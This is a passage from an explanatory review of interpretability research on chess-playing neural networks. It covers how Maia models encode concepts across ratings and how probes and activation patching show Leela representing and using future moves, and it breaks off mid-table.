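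Steering avoids part of the problem because it keeps the original policy head. If amplifying features for a threat makes the head respond to that threat, the head must already be sensitive to those features or to something closely related. But Jiao and colleagues chose the number of features and the strength separately for each concept and band, based on how often the steered network played the best move. Dealing with the concept is also beneficial in all these positions. Features for a different threat in the same position would be a better control than random features, which are unlikely to favour any relevant move.

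Steering also raised the probes' accuracy by 0.86 percentage points on average. Jiao and colleagues count this as practically unchanged because it lies within a margin of one point. The increase is small compared with the effect on the moves, but larger than the typical spread of 0.57 points across ratings, so better encoding may have contributed a little to the better play.

The original probabilities may be the simplest evidence that Maia-2 doesn't lose the best move at low ratings. In the puzzle described earlier, the model already gave the mating move a probability of 22% at a rating of 1100, without a new head, although it ranked another move first. If 45% of weak players blunder in the same way and 40% find the best move, an accurate model should rank the blunder first but still give the best move a high probability. A small increase in skill is then enough to reverse the order. Averaging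 the best move's original probability over all 1.15 million positions, separately for each band, would show how often this explains the change in top choice.

The probes and interventions make it likely that Maia-2 keeps information about current threats when playing at low ratings but gives it less weight. They are weaker evidence that it also computes why the best move is best at those ratings. In Sandmann and colleagues' experiments, discussed later, Leela can find a winning move internally and still play another.

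Jiao and colleagues included only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at a high enough rating, so their conclusion may not extend to positions it gets wrong at every rating. Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for those errors.

### Does a higher rating mean more look-ahead?

All 172 concepts are static, meaning a program can label them from the current board without trying any moves. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out planning over several moves and suggest it for future work. A player can notice that a bishop is under attack and still miss a combination that wins the attacking piece two moves later. Maia-2 could likewise represent the same threats at every rating but more of the likely continuation at higher ones.

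There is some reason to expect this in a network that imitates people. Litman cites a study by van Opheusden and colleagues in which human players planned further ahead as they gained expertise. But a network can predict moves without copying the process behind them. It could learn which moves strong players choose in certain patterns without representing the moves that follow.

Litman's own experiments with Maia-3, in which deeper attention heads mattered more at higher ratings, come closest to testing the link. For knight attacks on the king and queen, one head in the third of the eight layers contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in the sixth and eighth layers contributed four to eight times as much at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The network seems to keep its simpler computation and add more specialised ones, rather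 than only changing the weights of a fixed set of concepts.

The head in the sixth layer often attends from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could attack both that piece and another. The knight hasn't moved there yet, so the head might be representing a future move, but it could also be detecting a geometric pattern on the current board. Litman's experiments don't decode any later moves, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

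Interpreting individual heads is also risky. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman reports that a different Maia-3 head, which he had taken for a knight-fork detector, mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Ablating the head had lowered the model's scores for forks, but tests on specially constructed positions revealed its broader function.

No one seems to have published a test of whether the future moves represented in a Maia model become easier to decode as the rating rises. Monroe and colleagues describe their work on Maia-3's internal features as preliminary and leave planning to later research. Maia-3 would be easier to study than Maia-2 because it has a separate vector for each square where a future move might start or end.

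The experiment could use tactical puzzles with a forced line of play. Researchers would keep the position fixed, set both players' ratings to values from 700 to 2500, and train probes at each rating to predict where the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves of the line end. They would need to compare these probes with probes on a random network, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* does for Leela, and with a probe on the raw board. Using the same corrupted positions at every rating, they would then patch the activations at the squares where these moves end and measure whether the first move depends on them.

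| Accuracy of the probes as the rating rises | Effect of patching as the rating rises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same, above the baselines | Grows | The network represents the line at every rating but relies on it more at high ratings |
| Rises, above the baselines | Grows | The network represents more of the line at high ratings and uses it |
| Rises, above the baselines | Stays near zero | The network represents more of the line but does not use it for this choice |
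| Never exceeds the baselines | Stays near zero | The network probably relies on patterns on the current board |

The results could be misleading because Maia-3 chooses the correct first move more often at high ratings, and that move alone can make the third move easier to guess. The main comparison should therefore use positions where the network chooses the same first move at every rating. When Litman applied this restriction in his study of forks, 368 of his 500 positions with knight forks remained.

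A probe trained only on an engine's best line could also become less accurate at low ratings, even if the network represented just as many future moves. The engine's line assumes that the opponent finds the best reply, but a network imitating a weak player may represent a reply that a weak opponent would choose. Researchers could use puzzles where the opponent has only one legal reply at each step, or train a second set of probes on the continuation that Maia-3 predicts for players at those ratings.

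Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which can reveal a plan the player has already begun. Researchers could remove this clue by filling the history with copies of the current position, much as the network's developers do when earlier positions are unavailable.

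## Can a probe read out moves that have not been played yet?

Researchers haven't yet tested whether the Maia models represent future moves, but they have tested Leela. The third move of a line isn't on the current board, and Leela's training targets for a position are only the next move and the game's result. If a probe can read the third move from the activations for the current position, the network must have computed either that move or something closely correlated with it.

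### The puzzles

Lichess produces tactical puzzles automatically from human games. The player has exactly one winning move at every turn, and each puzzle comes with its principal variation. Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. To find the difficult ones, they used Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

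- Little Demon 2 gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on their later results.

The networks receive each position in the line as a separate input, so the second condition means that Leela would play the 3rd move once the first two were on the board, not that it predicts the move from the first position. The third condition makes the opponent's reply nearly forced. If the opponent had several reasonable replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one they chose, and no probe could predict it reliably.

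Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solves because they wouldn't know which moves to use as labels for the others. When Leela fails, it may be representing a wrong continuation, and they point out that there are many wrong continuations and only one correct one.

The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Little Demon 2 is probably especially weak at sacrifices, so the filters kept a larger share of them.

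### A probe for pairs of squares

Leela's policy head scores a move using only the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network similarly stores future moves on the squares involved. They had noticed an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. The probe compares two squares as an attention head does, by multiplying learned projections of their vectors, but its weights are new and trained to predict the 3rd move.

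Let h(y) be the vector at square y after a given layer, and let t₁ be the target square of the 1st move. The probe gives every square y a score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c

where U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities for the 3rd move's target square, t₃. The constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out. The two matrices contain 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 weights.

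If uₖ and vₖ are the rows of U and V, the score without the constant is

Σₖ (uₖ · h(y)) × (vₖ · h(t₁))

Each of the 32 terms is large only when both squares have the right properties. As a hypothetical example, one term might be large when t₁ is a square where a pawn has to capture and y is a square from which a rook could then give check. A linear probe on h(y) alone could learn that y is a promising square for a rook, but it couldn't combine this with information stored at t₁.

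A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then predicts which square the piece comes from, given t₃. In the earlier puzzle, where White plays a knight to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook mates on h4, the whole procedure works as follows:

1. Run Leela on the starting position, in which the rook is still on d4 and the knight has not moved, and record the 64 vectors after layer 12.
2. Take the 1st move's target square, g6, from Leela's own output.
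3. Score each of the 64 squares together with g6. The prediction is correct if h4 scores highest.
4. Score each of the 64 squares together with h4 using the second probe. The prediction is correct if d4 scores highest.

At no point does the network or the probe receive the position after the knight move or the capture.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles, about 15,750, and tested them on the rest. They trained separate probes for every layer and repeated the training five times. Changing the number of rows in U and V, or other training settings, made almost no difference.

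### How well it predicts the 3rd move

Probe accuracy mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. Probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reach 15%. Guessing a square at random would be right 1.6% of the time.

The 92% accuracy is for the target square. Jenner and colleagues sometimes describe it as the accuracy for the 3rd move, but they give no figure for the source square or the complete move.

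The rise through the layers is harder to interpret because the probe is given the 1st move's target square, which comes from the network's final output. A probe on layer 3 therefore receives information that the network may not have computed by that layer. This matters less in the last layers, whose vectors must contain the 1st move because the policy head uses them to choose it.

The curve also can't show whether the network computes the rook move before or after it selects the knight move. Leela might select the knight move by recognising a pattern and compute the continuation for its value head, since an upcoming checkmate is very useful for predicting the result. Patching and ablation, covered in the next section, test whether the choice of the knight move depends on the rook move.

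The average also hides differences between types of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues report that their results are weaker when the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. If 83% of the test puzzles are of the same-square type and the probe is right on all of those, its accuracy on the others is

(0.92 − 0.83) / 0.17 ≈ 53%

So the accuracy on puzzles with different squares could be between about 53% and just under 92%. Even 53% is far above 15%, but the result would then depend a good deal on sacrifices.

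### Moves further ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz extends the probes to the 7th move and to the opponent's replies. He sorts the puzzles by where the moves land, labeling each puzzle with one digit per move. Moves that land on the same square share a digit, and each new square gets a new digit. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 12345, five moves land on five different squares.

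Cruz reused the dataset of about 22,500 puzzles for moves up to the 5th and made a new set of about 2,200 puzzles for the 7th move. He gives the Little Demon 2 thresholds for the reused dataset as 5% and 70%, but Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.

Cruz plots the accuracies as curves without giving percentages. In 1123456 puzzles, accuracy falls as the move gets more distant. It generally increases through the layers, then drops sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads rely mainly on the next move, so little information about later moves is needed in the last layer. For the 7th move, the probe is only slightly more accurate than one on a random network. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, though Cruz also reports patching results for the 7th move.

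The decline with distance doesn't necessarily mean that Leela's look-ahead fades. To get enough seven-move puzzles, Cruz relaxed the filters. Little Demon 2 could give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but there was no such condition for the 5th or 7th. Suppose that the opponent's labelled reply is the natural one 80% of the time at each of the 2nd, 4th and 6th moves. The game would then follow the labelled line as far as the 7th move in only

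0.8³ ≈ 51%

of puzzles, and a network that looked ahead perfectly would often disagree with the label. The probe for the 7th move also had far fewer examples to learn from. With the same 70% split, 2,200 puzzles leave about 1,540 for training, and only some of those are of the type 1123456.

A network that represented only its own next two moves might be representing a plan without accounting for whether the opponent can stop it. Probing for the opponent's reply helps test this, but in most puzzles that reply, the 2nd move, lands on the same square as the 1st. Cruz therefore probed 12345 puzzles, where the opponent's replies land elsewhere. The probes predicted the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13.

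The opponent's 4th move was harder to predict than the player's 5th. Cruz suggests that Leela represents opponent moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The difference could also come from the labels. Lichess guarantees a single winning move for the player, but a losing opponent may have several equally bad replies, and the filters checked only the 2nd move. If the same 5th move wins against every possible 4th move, it is easier to predict than the 4th, even for a network that represents both players' moves equally well.

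On the random network, the probes were noticeably more accurate for the 1st and 2nd moves than for later ones. Cruz mentions common opening patterns as a possible reason. These moves may also depend more directly on the current position, which a random network partly preserves.

### What could produce 92% without look-ahead?

Selection alone can't explain the result, because Jenner and colleagues probed the random network on the same puzzles, also gave that probe the first move, and it reached only 15%. But the 92% is the accuracy on a small group of difficult, nearly forced puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often Leela represents a future move in an ordinary game.

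In a trained network, the vector for h4 probably contains facts about the current position, such as which pieces can reach h4 and whether a rook there would attack the king. A random network computes no such features in a usable form. Some of the 77-percentage-point gap between the two networks must therefore come from the trained network's better knowledge of the current board, which would help predict where an upcoming move will land. The comparison shows that the probe can't produce the result on its own, but it can't distinguish knowledge of the current position from representations of future moves.

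The most worrying case is a 3rd move that is already legal and attractive in the current position. Leela scores every legal move there, including moves it rejects. If the rook could already go to h4 and attack the king, h4 might stand out as the target of a good alternative 1st move. A probe could then pick h4 even if the network represented nothing that happens after the knight move.

The filters provide some protection against this, because Little Demon 2, a small trained network, gives the 3rd move a probability of at most 10% even after the first two moves have been played. But the probe has an advantage over Little Demon 2, because it is trained on puzzles in which the obvious move is always wrong.

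Recalling similar puzzles probably isn't enough either. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator to colour the two squares of the best move on a picture of a chess position. It chose the correct move in 56.0% of 10,000 new Lichess puzzles. Copying the move from the most similar training position worked only 18.6% of the time, even with three million puzzles to copy from, whereas Jenner and colleagues' probe had about 15,750. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the 1st move, while the probe predicts the 3rd, which may be easier to look up once the 1st is known.

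Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports a baseline that predicts the third move from only the board and the first move. Several other controls are missing too.

| Missing control | Result that would favour look-ahead |
|---|---|
| Train a separate network on the board and the 1st move to predict the 3rd | It does much worse than the probe on Leela |
| Guess the target square of Leela's second-choice move in the starting position | The guess is rarely right, and the probe still works when the 3rd move isn't yet legal |
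| Give the trained probe the target square of a different 1st move | Its prediction changes to a move that would follow that one |
| Probe a weaker trained network on the same puzzles | Accuracy is much lower, although the network represents the current board well |
| Give each combination of piece and target square for the 1st move a random "3rd move" label | A probe trained on these labels does badly |
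| Probe positions from ordinary games | The probe still beats the other baselines when the continuation is nearly forced |

An early training version of Leela would be a better choice of weaker network than Little Demon 2. It would have the same architecture and the same number of values per square, so a difference in probe accuracy would have to come from what the network had learned. If the probe did almost as well on a version that couldn't solve the puzzles, decoding the 3rd move would be weak evidence of how Leela solves them.

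Ordinary positions often have no single best line, so researchers could use Leela's own moves as labels, playing its first choice for both sides and recording the third move. This would also provide labels for puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues have already applied the probes to some of these, where Leela finds the winning move in a middle layer but plays another, as a later section describes.

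Small changes to the board would make an even more specific test. Razlighi and colleagues altered one piece in each of thousands of positions. When the best move stayed the same, their image model kept its choice 82.3% of the time. When the best move changed, it kept its old choice only 35.3% of the time and found the new best move 39.5% of the time. For Leela, researchers could look for changes that leave the 1st move correct but change the best 3rd move. A probe that relied on the general shape of the attack would tend to keep predicting the old 3rd move, while one that read out a calculated line should predict the new one.

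### Language models and models trained on move lists

Decoding what comes later has a precedent in language models. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues showed that a language model's activations at one token contain some information about later tokens. Jenner and colleagues note that this work doesn't focus on whether that information affects the next token. Lindsey and colleagues later addressed that question more directly in an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They found that the model represents a goal in advance and uses it to shape the text leading up to it. Their evidence covers planning over a single line of text.

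No one appears to have published a probe for future moves in a chess language model trained on game transcripts, or in an Othello model. In its survey of earlier work, *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, credits Leela with representing future moves, but credits transcript-trained models only with representing the board and the players' strength.

The closest experiment on Othello tests models' behaviour rather than their internal representations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard had their models generate two consecutive moves instead of one. A language model normally adds each generated move to its input before generating the next, so it can produce a legal second move without having represented that move when it chose the first. Success on this test is therefore not evidence of look-ahead.

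A network trained on strong Othello games would be a better subject for a future-move probe than Othello-GPT, whose training games are random. If ten moves are legal in a random game, a probe can predict the next one only about 10% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the board. For the move after that, the board is uncertain too.

Karvonen's chess models are more promising, since human players often choose a move because of what they intend to play next. Memorised games are unlikely to be a problem after the opening. In a sample of 100 games the model played, none matched a training game by the 10th turn.

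The probe should use the vector at the last character before a move begins, because each token is a single character and a vector from the middle of a move already contains part of that move. From there, it should predict the target square of the same player's following move. Exchanges should be analysed separately, because players so often recapture on the same square that a probe could do well by learning this habit.

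Lichess puzzles would allow a direct comparison with Leela. They come from recorded games, so researchers could give a model trained on transcripts the moves that led to each puzzle and probe for the 3rd move of the solution. Karvonen's models are far weaker than Leela and would probably fail most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, so the experiment would need easier ones. A guess at the 3rd move from the current board is more likely to be right on easier puzzles, so the baseline given the board and the 1st move would matter even more than it does for Leela.

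## Does the network use the future moves it represents?

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's choice of the 1st move depends on the 3rd move that the probe decodes. They changed the activations on particular squares in the same puzzles and measured how much the log odds of the correct 1st move fell.

### Choosing the altered position

Their main method was activation patching, and its results depend heavily on how the altered position differs from the original. If a new enemy pawn attacks the square where the 1st move lands, almost any chess network will give that move a lower probability, and patching will mostly reveal where Leela represents the attack. Jenner and colleagues wanted alterations that spoil the 1st move for less obvious reasons. They found them automatically with Little Demon 2, the small network they had also used to select the puzzles:

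1. Generate a few hundred versions of the position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square.
2. Keep the versions in which Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
3. Discard those in which the log odds that Little Demon 2 gives this move fall by more than 0.2.
4. Discard those that Leela's value head rates as clearly better for the player, because the original move may then lose out only to a new and even better one, such as capturing a queen.
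5. From the remaining versions, pick the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

Leela gives the best move a probability of at least 50% in the original position, so step 2 guarantees that the move's log odds fall by at least 2.2. Step 3 limits the fall for Little Demon 2 to 0.2, which would lower a move's probability from 10% to 8.3%.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square h4 and Black's king on h8. An extra pawn on h6 would make the knight sacrifice bad by blocking the mate, but a player would have to think of the rook move to see why.

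The procedure roughly controls for the cues that Little Demon 2 responds to. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and surely responds to many patterns that the small network misses, so the procedure can't separate those patterns from look-ahead. A later section discusses this objection. As with the puzzle filters, Jenner and colleagues did not tune the thresholds on their results.

### Which squares matter in which layers

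Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the altered square has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, patching the first move's target square has the largest effect, as expected, since the policy head reads that move's score partly from that square.

In the middle layers, the 3rd move's target square becomes unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88 on average. As a strict comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the roughly 61 squares other than the altered square and the two targets. That effect averages only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

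At the input, h4 is the same in both versions of the knight puzzle, so any difference between the two h4 vectors after layer 10 must have come from h6 through attention. By then, Leela has moved information about the alteration to h4, where the rook would land, and its later layers use it to score the knight move. This is what one would expect if the network represents the rook move at h4 and checks whether it works.

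For comparison, replacing all 64 vectors would reproduce the altered run, in which the log odds fall by at least 2.2. If Leela's probability for a move drops from 80% to 5%, for example, the log odds fall by 4.3, and an effect of 1.88 is a little under half of that. A single square in a middle layer can therefore account for a large part of the change, but other squares or earlier computations usually contribute too.

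Patching the squares the pieces start from has little effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why Leela relies mainly on target squares. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz found no significant difference between cases where two moves share a starting square and cases where they don't.

### The attention head L12H12

If information at h4 affects the choice of the knight move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

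An attention head updates each square with a weighted sum of messages from all squares. For g6, the update is proportional to

Σⱼ A(g6, j) × v(j)

where v(j) is the message from square j, and A(g6, j) is the attention weight that determines how much of it reaches g6. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. The head therefore often moves information backward along the line of play, from a later move to an earlier one.

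Setting this one weight to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. However, zeroing it removes more than one number's worth of information, since it blocks all 32 numbers in the L12H12 message.

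The position of L12H12 in the network fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target dominates after layer 12. However, zeroing the weight has an effect of less than 1.5 in most puzzles, so Leela must often either use other routes or not depend on this information.

The head's role is also less clear when the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. In these positions, zeroing the other 4,095 attention weights does more damage than zeroing the one between the two target squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function here.

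### Blocking the consequences of the 3rd move

A network that looks ahead must also compute the effects of future moves. Leela has many heads whose attention pattern matches how one type of piece moves. In a knight head, each square attends mainly to squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

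The researchers suspected that Leela uses these heads partly to work out the effects of a piece that hasn't arrived yet. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move and zeroed every weight that moves information out of that move's target square, except the one leading back to the square the piece comes from. They kept that weight in each head so that Leela could still represent the move itself.

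The intervention lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose line continues after the 3rd move, because a line that ends there may leave few consequences to work out. The knight puzzle illustrates the method but wasn't among them, since it ends in mate at the 3rd move.

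With a rook move, the intervention zeroes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, compared with one weight in L12H12. So the 60% does not mean these 29 heads are more important than L12H12.

The comparison with a random square is also a fairly weak test. The 3rd move's target is usually near the pieces involved in the play, and the rook heads may carry information about its current state, such as whether a rook could pass through it. A stricter control would use another square that the same piece could reach and that is equally close to the enemy king. If blocking information from that square did little harm, it would be much harder to attribute the special importance of the 3rd move's target to the current board.

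### Later moves and the opponent's replies

Cruz extended the patching experiments to the 5th and 7th moves, again sorting the puzzles by which moves share a target square. He included only types with at least 50 puzzles.

The importance of a future move depends heavily on how it relates to the two moves before it. The table describes three consecutive moves, by the player, the opponent and the player again.

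| Where the three moves land | Effect of patching the last one's target | Example for the 3rd move | Example for the 5th move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent replies on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong | 112 | 11223 |
| On three different squares | Moderate | 123 | 11234 |
| The player's second move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak | 122 | 11233 |

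The same order holds for the 3rd and 5th moves, and partly for the 7th. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela processes moves at different distances in similar ways. Head L12H12 provides some support, because in 11223 puzzles it carries information from the 5th move's target to the targets of both the 1st and 3rd moves. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it also carries a little from the 7th move's target to the 1st move's target. We wouldn't expect this from a head that had learned only one fixed relation between the 3rd move and the 1st.

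The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 mainly carries information from the 3rd move, although Cruz expected the 5th. In 12344 puzzles, he could not tell what the head was doing. Patching the 7th move's target has only a small effect, and he concludes that the 7th move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Leela also seems to use different heads in different situations. L12H12 stands out in 112 puzzles, where patching its output causes an average drop of 0.73, but no single head stands out in 122 or 123 puzzles. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In several types of five-move puzzle, another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's, and it matters more when there is no mate.

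Probes can decode the opponent's moves (the 2nd and 4th), but patching the target of either move had no significant effect of its own in any of the puzzle types. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations that are consistent with look-ahead. The reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, and hiding the opponent's best reply should, if anything, make the 1st move look better.

The choice of square may matter too. The patch comes from a position in which the first move fails, and it may fail because the opponent has a new reply that lands on a different square. Patching the target of the old reply would then miss the relevant information. Researchers could test this by using an engine to find the best reply in the altered position and patching that reply's target instead.

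*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one position in which information about a possible reply affects the choice of move. White can give mate by capturing on h7 with the queen, and the newer BT4 network gives this move a probability of 28.75%. The study breaks BT4's computation down into features, one of which marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. This feature is active on g7 but not on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks the rook. When the researchers copied the feature's activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended h7, the move's probability fell to 9.32%.

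This edit has a clearer meaning than most patches because it inserts one specific false fact, that a rook defends h7. The network then less often plays a move that would lose the queen if a rook did defend h7. However, this defence is a relation on the current board, and a network can use it without representing the rook's capture of the queen as a future move.

### Positions with two good lines

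Jenner and colleagues studied positions with one clearly best line, so their results can't show whether Leela compares lines. Cruz looked for puzzles in which it hesitates between two. He required that:

- Leela gives each of two 1st moves at least 30%;
- after either move, it gives one reply at least 70%, and then one 3rd move at least 70%;
- one of the two lines is the correct solution, which has exactly three moves and doesn't end in mate;
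- the 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

The study found 609 suitable puzzles among about four million from Lichess. For each one, it altered the position to spoil the first moves of both lines, then patched one square at a time. If Leela looks ahead along both lines, damaging the third move of one should make Leela more likely to choose the other.

Patching the 1st move of one line consistently raised the log odds of the other line's 1st move. Patching the 3rd move often did too, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line. They were largest in the types of puzzle where L12H12 is usually active. Cruz writes that this patching often leads Leela to pick the other line, but he reports average changes in log odds, not how often its first choice changed. His plots cover 267 of the 609 puzzles, from four types with 36, 111, 49 and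 71 puzzles.

Part of the shift would occur in any network with a softmax. Suppose that Leela gives line A 50%, line B 40% and all other moves 10%. A patch lowers the raw score of B's 1st move by 1 and leaves every other score alone. The probability of A becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 × e⁻¹ + 0.1) ≈ 67%

and its log odds rise by 0.70, although the network hasn't reassessed A at all. The rise for A therefore adds little to the finding that damage at the target of B's 3rd move lowers the score of B's 1st move and spares A's.

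To find out whether the network also reassesses A, researchers could compare it with an unrelated third move X. The softmax leaves this quantity unchanged unless one of the two raw scores changes:

ln(P(A) / P(X)) = z(A) − z(X)

If damaging B raised A relative to X, the effect would come from inside the network. Cruz doesn't report this comparison.

The absence of such an effect wouldn't rule out search. A network could follow each line separately, score the line's 1st move according to how the line ends, and let the softmax compare the scores. This fits the attention results in the two-line puzzles, where L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move of each line to the 1st move of the same line, with little exchange between the lines.

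*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports a similar separation in BT4. For each of the network's top two moves, the researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The two lists overlapped by 7.05% on average (shared features divided by all distinct features across both lists), or about 13 shared features. When the same piece made both moves, the overlap was 13.7%, or about 24 shared features. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than features for the other move.

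Leela's design encourages this separation because the policy head scores each move from its starting and destination squares. We would also expect separate features if the network evaluated each move with separate heuristics. The features show that the network can assess two moves in parallel, but not that it looks ahead to what follows either move.

Cruz's experiment comes close to showing search, but it doesn't show that Leela estimates how each line ends. Every patch degrades a line, and a damaged representation could lower a move's score without any such estimate. A better test would improve one line by a known amount. Researchers could alter a position so that the 3rd move of line B captures a rook instead of a knight, then patch only that move's target square into the original run. If Leela chooses by outcomes, the score of B's 1st move should rise, and it should rise more when the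 extra material is more valuable. The test should also include lines that Leela clearly rejects, because a network might follow two lines only when it already rates both highly.

In episode *38.3* of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had tried something similar on a few positions they had set up, where two different first moves led to much the same checkmate. Leela's evaluation stayed high when the researchers intervened on one of the moves, but dropped when they intervened on both. Jenner compares this to a logical "or", or to taking the maximum over the two lines. The researchers never turned this into a systematic experiment because it was hard to find many suitable positions automatically.

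The same pattern could arise if the network added up the evidence instead of taking a maximum. Suppose the log odds of winning are −2 without either mate and each mate adds 5. The winning chances are then 99.97% with both mates, 95% with one and 12% with neither, so the evaluation would stay high after the first intervention and collapse after the second. In log odds, however, adding would produce two equal falls, while taking a maximum would produce no fall after the first intervention. The test also concerns the evaluation, so it doesn't show how Leela chooses between the two moves.

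Cruz found no Lichess puzzles of type 112 in which Leela's top two moves both force mate with the player's next move, so he constructed some. In these positions, L12H12 also connected the 3rd move of one line with the 1st move of the other. This might be a form of comparison or a mistake in an unfamiliar kind of position. Leela didn't always find a mate, even when the positions were simple.

### How far the causal evidence reaches

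The experiments support the claim that Leela's choice depends on information at the squares of future moves, at least in difficult, nearly forced puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that this happens in every position. Jenner told Filan that the interventions have no effect even in some of the selected puzzles. He looked at some of these and thought each had a reasonable explanation, but acknowledged that this might not convince readers.

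His best guess is that some look-ahead always takes place, because a network would find it hard to switch off whole circuits, and that in easier positions heuristics already determine the move. This is difficult to test with patching alone, because damaging one component may change little if heuristics and look-ahead favour the same move, or if Leela stores similar information in several places. In the BT4 position described above, three features in different layers carry information about the d3 bishop to h7, where the bishop supports the queen. Blocking this flow in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. A weak effect at one square or head is therefore poor evidence that the network isn't looking ahead.

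The interventions also don't show which algorithm Leela uses. Jenner says the experiments don't distinguish between starting from an attractive checkmate and looking for a move that prepares it, and taking each candidate move and looking for good follow-ups. L12H12 shows one route by which later moves influence earlier ones, but not how Leela finds the later moves.

Another gap is that no one has made Leela follow a different plan by editing a future move. Researchers could change the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board and predict which moves would become legal. Jenner and his colleagues subtracted the direction their future-move probe had found in Leela. This often made the network play worse, but so did other changes of a similar size. They have no result in which adding a direction from the probe made the network choose a specific different move. Such a result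 would be much harder to explain as general damage.

Information about a future move can also reach the 1st move's square without determining the network's move. Cruz found that when the correct line ended in checkmate but Leela preferred another move, L12H12 still attended mainly to the mating line's squares.

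## If the network finds the winning move internally, does it play it?

Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find out how often Leela discards a correct move and why, so they looked for puzzles in which a middle layer of the T82 network favours the winning move but the output doesn't. They first posted the study in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and have since revised and renamed it.

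### Reading a move from a middle layer

The logit lens, which researchers first used on language models, passes a middle layer's activations directly to the network's output part. For Leela, this means giving the policy head all 64 square vectors from a layer such as layer 8. The resulting probabilities show which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

In most modern transformers this is simple, because each step within a layer only adds an update f(h) to the vector h:

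h_new = h + f(h)

Skipping the later layers just means setting their updates to zero. Leela also rescales the vector after every addition:

h_new = Norm(2.34h + f(h))

Norm subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The policy head was trained on vectors that had gone through all of these steps, so a vector taken directly from layer 8 is in the wrong form for it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later updates to zero but kept the rescaling, except for the added constants. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

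The researchers could instead have trained a small extra component to translate middle-layer activations into the final prediction. But training it to match the final output would tend to erase the disagreements they wanted to study.

Policies read from different layers played each other to test whether the readings were meaningful. Leela's layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Source of the moves | Elo |
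|---|---|
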